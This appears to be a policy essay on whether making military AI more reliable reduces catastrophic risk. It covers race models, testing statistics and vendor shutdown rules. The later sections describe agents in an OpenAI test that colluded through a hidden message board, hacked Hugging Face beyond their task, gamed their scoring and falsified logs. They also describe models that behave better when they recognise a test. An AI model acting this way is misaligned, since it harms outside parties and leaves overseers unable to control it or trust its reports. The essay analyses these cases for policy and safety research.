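*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. If computing gets cheaper for all developers, they spend more on both safety and performance. Whether this makes them safer depends on how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. In one version of the model, doubling both kinds of spending lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%, and in another it raises them by 19%.

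In this model, a big enough subsidy to a single developer always makes the race safer, because its rivals are no longer a threat and it can be more careful. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous. Four contracts of equal size look more like a general price cut than a decisive subsidy. Advocates who hope defence money will strengthen the most responsible company therefore can't assume that a small amount will make the race safer.

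### Whether the use would happen anyway

Defenders of the adoption argument can reply that armed forces are adopting AI whether or not it becomes more reliable. In the opening example, the old program would have failed 20 times in 20,000 uses, as many times as the improved one did in 200,000. If the old program would have been used more than 20,000 times anyway, the improvement reduced the number of failures, even though the total rose over the year. If it would have been used 200,000 times, the improvement prevented 180 failures.

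The Pentagon's record supports this reply for office tools, and probably for Maven, since it adopted both without waiting for much assurance that they were reliable. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* made a similar point about AI in general, saying that few developers were holding back much out of concern for safety, so safety work could do little to make them less cautious. This reply becomes weaker the more developers and governments do hold dangerous systems back.

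If doubt about a system's reliability isn't holding back its adoption, making it more reliable lowers the risk but doesn't speed up adoption, so claim 1 fails for that system. If doubt is holding it back, making it more reliable speeds up adoption and may raise the total risk. An advocate can therefore promise both faster adoption and lower risk only for systems whose use will grow by a smaller factor than their failure rate falls. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for any military AI system.

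Another reply is that using untested systems is worse. This is true when an official would otherwise deploy a system without testing it, because honest tests then keep out bad systems without increasing use. But it is a reason to fund testing more than reliability, and only if a bad result can stop a system from being used.

The strongest reply is that rivals will not wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why even a huge danger may not slow a race. A catastrophe would hurt both sides, whoever caused it. If a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, a state faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it waits or goes first, so it ignores that risk and considers only what it would gain by winning.

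That reasoning depends on the rival's system being just as dangerous whatever the state does, but the state's choices can affect the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research on each generation of AI and draws people and computing power away from it. A race would then weaken the research that was supposed to make it safe. In the model of two bitter rivals, each team's caution also depends on how much pressure the other puts on it.

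### Conditions, subsidies and waivers

Suppose an authority that both teams obey forbids either to deploy its AI unless the chance of disaster is 10% or less. Both would like to cut more corners, but they have to take 90% of full precautions, and the race ends in disaster 10% of the time. If the research then removes a fifth of the danger, the teams can meet the condition with 87.5% of full precautions. Both move a little faster and the chance of disaster stays at 10%, whereas without the authority's limit the same research raised it to 60%.

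| Policy | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No policy | 50% |
| Research subsidy alone | 60% |
| Condition on both teams | 10% |
| Condition on both teams, with the subsidy | 10% |
| Condition on one team only | 20% |

The last row of the table shows what happens if only one team has to meet the condition, which is relevant to the claim that rivals will not wait. The rival is more likely to win, so it has less reason to cut corners. Its best choice rises from 50% to about 75% of full precautions, and it wins 64% of the time. The restricted team wins less often, but its wins are much safer. Its chance of winning safely rises from 25% to 33%, so by its own reckoning it is better off with the rule.

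This result holds only if the rival fears a disaster, knows about the rule and believes that the other team will follow it. Otherwise, a condition that binds only one side is much less attractive. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds a similar benefit from commitment in a different setting, where one company makes a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules can backfire, but suitable standards for both companies improve both safety and performance. Most military AI has the same two layers, as with Claude inside Maven.

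A reliability standard for each system does not limit how often people use it. The program in the opening example could meet a standard of 1 failure in 10,000 uses and still fail 20 times a year if people used it 200,000 times. To keep the total at 10, an agency would have to cap use at 100,000 a year or tighten the standard to 1 in 20,000 as use grows. It could also approve use in batches and count the failures in each batch before allowing the next.

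Waivers can quickly undo a condition. In this model, if one of the two teams gets a waiver and the other knows it, the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 20%, the same as under a rule that binds only one team. The other team can then cite its rival's waiver and ask for its own. If both get waivers, the chance of disaster returns to 50%, its level with no policy. If the government has also paid for the research, it rises to 60%.

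How much damage waivers do depends on how often officials grant them and why. The average chance of disaster is 14% if both teams get waivers in one race out of ten, and 30% if they get them in half of all races. A missile attack gives a ship's captain a reason for a waiver, but such attacks are rare and testers can examine the system afterwards. A team can always cite the risk of falling behind a rival, so a board that accepts this reason will end up waiving the condition in the cases it was written for.

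## Which catastrophic risks a fielding test misses

A fielding condition covers only what its drafters thought to include, even if nobody waives it. An agency that buys the truck-spotting program needs to know whether the program will find trucks often enough to be worth using where the agency's units operate. Preventing a catastrophe requires knowing the worst that the program or a more capable successor could do, including if it is stolen or before any agency has bought it. Claim 4, that the same spending lowers catastrophic risk, is true only where the evidence gathered for the buyer also covers these wider risks.

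The table shows how improving each of the White House's four properties would probably affect five kinds of catastrophe. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Kind of catastrophe | Reliability | Robustness | Steerability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare malfunction in a critical system | Helps | Helps | Little effect | Helps if people have time to act |
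| AI pursuing a goal that nobody wanted | Makes the AI better at it | Lets it succeed in more settings | Helps most | Helps unless the AI evades it |
| Fast escalation between two sides' systems | Little effect | Little effect | Helps if both sides set limits | Helps if people have time to act |
| Misuse by a thief or rogue insider | Serves the misuser | Serves the misuser | Serves the misuser | Helps if someone else is watching |
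| A leader using AI to seize power | Serves the leader | Serves the leader | Serves the leader | Depends on who holds the controls |

Better reliability clearly helps only against malfunctions. When the goal is bad, or the person in charge is, it makes the danger worse.

### Failures too rare to test for

Most buyers care about failures that happen often enough to disrupt daily work, but a single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Rare failures are very expensive to rule out by testing.

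If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so after n clean trials they can say that

p is below about 3/n.

That is why the official in the earlier model needed about 300 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. If the system fails once, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

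Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. At 200,000 uses a year, it means an 18% chance of at least one disaster each year. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 20 million, and testing for that rate requires about 60 million trials without a failure.

Software makes large numbers of trials possible. If each trial took a minute, 1,000 copies of a program could finish 60 million in six weeks. But the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sixty million variations on 100 scenarios miss whatever those scenarios leave out, and in the worst case they provide only as much evidence as 100 trials, enough to show a failure rate below 3%. Somebody also has to judge the results, and a program that judges them may overlook the same failures.

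Engineers often avoid the problem by combining safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 1,000 times, both will fail together once in a million. Testers can check each one with about 3,000 trials. This works well for valves and circuit breakers, but an AI agent trying to get past its safeguards may use what it learned from defeating one to defeat the next, in which case the failures are not independent.

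### Tests that a model recognises

A language model, unlike a brake, may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In 2025, researchers found that leading models could often tell the two apart, and developers reported that some models behaved better when they recognised a test. A model can do this without planning to deceive anyone, since it may have learned in training that caution is rewarded in certain kinds of situation.

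Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real uses but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 99% of tests. It will misbehave in only one test out of 2,000, so it has an 86% chance of passing all 300 of the official's trials. An ordinary system that misbehaved 5% of the time in tests as well would almost never pass them all. If the model recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

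Tests can also miss problems because they are too short or too simple. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them. Relying on early users to find failures may be acceptable inside a software company that can withdraw a model quickly, but it is a poor way to learn about a system that controls weapons.

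Militaries can test models on classified scenarios that developers have never seen and so cannot train on. The test range proposed in NSPM-11 could therefore provide better evidence than public benchmarks, at least until models have been tested there enough to learn its patterns.

### Dependable pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 35% of ten-step tasks. If engineers raise its success rate to 99% per step, it will finish about 90%. A buyer would welcome that improvement, but if the agent is pursuing a harmful goal that takes ten steps, its chance of achieving the harm also rises from about 35% to 90%.

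OpenAI faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is useful when a military planner meets an obstacle, but dangerous if the obstacle is a rule the planner is supposed to obey.

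Even when the goal is wrong, reliability helps because consistent mistakes are easier to diagnose. The agent in CNAS's example always ran to the right-hand edge, so the researchers could see what it had learned as soon as they moved the coin, though they had to think of that test first. They would have needed many more trials to understand an erratic agent.

### Systems that work as intended

A catastrophe can happen without any fault. Two rival air defence systems could each have ten levels of alert, the highest being an order to fire, and each could respond to any threatening move by going one level above the other side. If each response took a minute, they could escalate from the lowest level to the highest in nine minutes. Both systems would have followed their instructions perfectly, and each would have passed any trial its owner ran on it alone.

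Testing the two systems together would expose the problem, but neither side can do so because it doesn't know the other's rules. A simpler remedy is to make each system stop at a certain level until a person approves the next step. This slows the system down, and the buyer wanted it for its speed, so a commander may see the safeguard as a loss of performance.

A fielding test can also overlook the risk of misuse. A steerable system follows the objectives of whoever controls it, so it may work as well for someone using stolen credentials as for an officer. Access controls and independent monitoring help, but performance tests do not measure these safeguards.

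The hardest case is a seizure of power by a leader who has lawful control. Such leaders have needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd or officials could leak the plan. AI that obediently does this work would remove some of that protection, and would be rated a success in a test of steerability. In NSPM-11, the White House forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for following the rules. EPIC dismisses the memorandum's language on rights and civil liberties as "lip service". Even if officials are sincere, the rules apply to people, and a system can have all four properties and still help someone break them.

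Developers could train models to refuse such orders. But that would give a private company some power over what a government can do, which was the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. A model might also refuse a legitimate order during an emergency. Splitting control between several officials would be a less drastic protection, though it would make the system slower to use.

### Harm before anyone buys

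A fielding test comes too late if a model causes harm while still running on its developer's computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR sent two of its staff to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

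OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software in a specified way. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, an unintended result of how they chose the tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

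The agents cooperated closely. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the group. Many recognised in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was outside their task, but joined in anyway. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

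Within hours, the agents got the answers to their tasks by working out how the test generated them. They kept going because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they found the answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A tester who knew only the real scoring rules would have had no reason to expect the attack.

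The two accounts differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would remove one reason to attack, but an agent trying to deceive its evaluator might respond to a stricter test with more elaborate deception.

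Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected something much smaller. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she recalls suspecting that reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled. But she found that separate agents had formed large teams to cheat.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, so no agency would have tested it before buying. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking for the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An agency that tested the commercial version might therefore have found little wrong with it, and that version might in fact have suited the agency's purposes.

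The incident was far from a catastrophe, and the conditions were unusual. OpenAI had asked the models to hack something, reduced their safeguards and given many of them impossible tasks. METR's evidence is also limited, because OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Still, METR's findings are good evidence that a model can seriously harm outsiders before its developer has decided whether to release it.

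OpenAI also had earlier warnings. An internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the shared software store, which erased the board, and resumed testing. On the day they finished, agents created a new board. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers.

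According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. Governments can evidently be exposed to a model's behaviour without adopting the model.

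OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* recognised that a model can be dangerous before release. It required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and during development for models that reached a higher level, "Critical". To reduce the danger before release, a government would need to set conditions on training and internal use. Agencies could help by refusing to buy from developers with poor controls in their laboratories, but they would then have to inspect the company as well as the product. The nearest provision in NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with security, such as vetting staff and protecting data centres, but most of that help is meant to stop outsiders from stealing models.

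### Who may switch a model off

NSPM-11 creates a further problem by treating protection against vendor interference as part of assurance. The White House tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or to prevent its use. The wording leaves some doubt whether a company could take any of these actions with government approval, or could only modify the system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) more clearly allows a company to disable, degrade or modify a system with prior approval.

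The rule exists because switching off an AI system that helps a ship shoot down incoming missiles could kill the crew if it happened during an attack. The vendor may not know that an attack is under way. It might also be acting under pressure from a foreign government, or an enemy might have broken into the company and taken over its controls. A remote switch that lets the vendor stop a dangerous system also gives hackers a target.

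The vendor may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous, because it studies the model in its own laboratory and sees how other customers use it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. It could act quickly because the model was its own and nobody's mission depended on it. If a similar model were running on a military network, the company would have to persuade an official to shut it down while the official's unit was using it. That official might not be cleared to see the company's research, or might not understand it.

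Neither the vendor nor the commander is likely to weigh all the harm that could come from keeping or withdrawing a model. Suppose withdrawal does 1 unit of harm and a disaster does 1,000. If the model has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, keeping it does 10 units of harm on average, so someone should withdraw it. But a commander who counts only the 5% of the damage that would fall on their own forces puts that harm at 0.5 units and keeps the model. If the chance is only 0.01%, keeping the model does 0.1 units of harm on average, so it should stay in service. But a vendor that counts all of that harm and only 5% of the harm from withdrawal, or 0.05 units, would switch it off.

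The rule therefore corrects one mistake but makes the other more likely. A company that suspended its models several times for sound safety reasons might also lose its government contracts, because the memorandum penalises repeated interference. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, but a vendor deciding whether to report a problem cannot count on getting one.

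The government can avoid much of this conflict by having its own means of shutting the system off. Controllability already requires that someone can take corrective action, and Nguyen, in his half of the assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, reads the memorandum as requiring systems that are "severable the moment it goes wrong." But someone with the authority to stop the system must hear about the danger in time. In July, agents shared a way into Hugging Face early one morning, and hundreds were taking part in the attack by the afternoon. OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order to halt.

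A contract could require vendors to report dangerous behaviour immediately, and could name a government officer who must respond within an hour. The agency could decide in advance which findings would trigger a suspension, and keep a simpler system ready to take over. Both measures would also help commanders, since a ship with a backup is safer whatever causes the failure. The published text of NSPM-11 requires neither a report nor a deadline, though its classified annex may.

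### Research that serves both aims

Some research both helps a buyer and reduces catastrophic risk, but a buyer would not always choose it first. In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher then at the University of California, Berkeley, gave each of ten research fields a score out of 10 for how much he thought it would help prevent human extinction. He gave interpretability and accountability 8 each, and robustness to unfamiliar conditions 1.

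The scores were one person's judgement, and they are now six years old. If Critch was roughly right, they weaken claim 4, because a military whose drones fail under jamming will naturally pay for robustness. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced a broader ranking from a survey of 53 specialists on 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. They rated monitoring AI agents and testing for deception among the most promising. An agency might buy both, but it would have to ask for them specifically, not just for a dependable product.

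Interpretability has the strongest claim to serve both aims. An agency could use it to correct a model's outdated facts, as the memo for FAS proposes. A researcher worried about catastrophe could use it to look for a hidden trigger or a goal that the model conceals in tests, which more trials may never reveal. But even if interpretability can explain a wrong answer, it may not be able to rule out a concealed goal. The memo acknowledges that interpretability is difficult and has sceptics, and recommends evaluations and control measures alongside it.

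Monitoring serves both aims if it covers the right behaviour. A buyer would naturally watch for falling accuracy, but the agents in July were working very effectively. After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning that its models had written during training and found that they had increasingly tried to probe their surroundings and contact other agents. By then it had adjusted its monitoring to look for exactly what had gone wrong, but the same records could have warned it earlier. Similar records would be just as useful to an agency whose agents had begun to exceed their orders.

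The records need protection from tampering. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it examined, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases it found were small tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that they were mostly trying to fool the scoring program. But an investigator cannot rely on a log that the system under investigation can edit. Keeping the log on a separate computer protects it from both a foreign hacker and the model.

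Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of these measures. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Military buyers would learn from a shared record which failures to test for, and researchers would get examples of the small failures that may come before a large one.

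The White House defines AI incident response mainly in terms of worse performance and lost data. An agent that did its job perfectly while breaking into another agency's computers might not obviously count as an incident. Adding unauthorised actions to the definition would cover such cases and would take almost no effort. The agency and the vendor would also have to report to each other, since the vendor cannot see what happens on a classified network and the agency may not be able to explain it without the vendor's help.

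### The safety engineers' objection

The concern so far has been that ordinary reliability work neglects catastrophic risks. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, challenge claim 4 from the opposite direction. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that talk of catastrophic AI and an arms race has weakened the ordinary standards that already protect people from dangerous machines.

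Those standards start with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop the approach for nuclear power during the Cold War. He recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the routine risks people already accept. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to tolerate. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now measure the risk and also decide how much of it is tolerable.

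Engineers then turn the decision into a number the system must meet. One common scale, the safety integrity level, limits how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate each level allows.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
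| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

Finally, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies use the term for much vaguer documents, in which they claim, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't specify how unlikely one must be. An official who recognizes the term may approve a system that has never met the standard for a safety case. Khlaaf and West also reject general tests of a model's abilities as evidence for military use, pointing out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not aircraft in general.

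They are largely right about the use of terms, and the White House's four definitions, which set no thresholds, have the same weakness. They also make a good case that the race with China has been used to justify accepting more risk, as Hegseth did openly nine months after their paper appeared. Their evidence that fear of extinction also led to accepting more risk is weaker. Hegseth justified speed by the danger of falling behind, and the campaigners who most fear extinction want development to slow down or stop.

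The July incident counters another part of their criticism. In April 2025 they could describe claims about AI undermining its own safeguards as speculative and impossible to verify. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got around several safeguards without anyone telling them to.

Traditional methods also require a defined use and environment, which a general-purpose model does not have during training. Khlaaf and West could reply that a training run is an industrial process with identifiable hazards, such as an agent reaching the internet, and that engineers could set a limit for each. OpenAI has moved some way towards that position. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called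 full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

Others who worry about catastrophe also borrow from safety engineering. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Khlaaf and West accept that applying systematic safety methods to tests of AI capabilities can be constructive.

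For much of what armed forces buy, reliability testing is the better guide. An agency can decide how often the truck-spotting program may fail, test it where the unit will use it, and reject it if it fails too often. Such testing would also have exposed the weakness of buying a language model based on general benchmarks. It works less well for a model that may recognise the test, because 30,000 trials without a failure would then show only how the model behaves when it is being tested.
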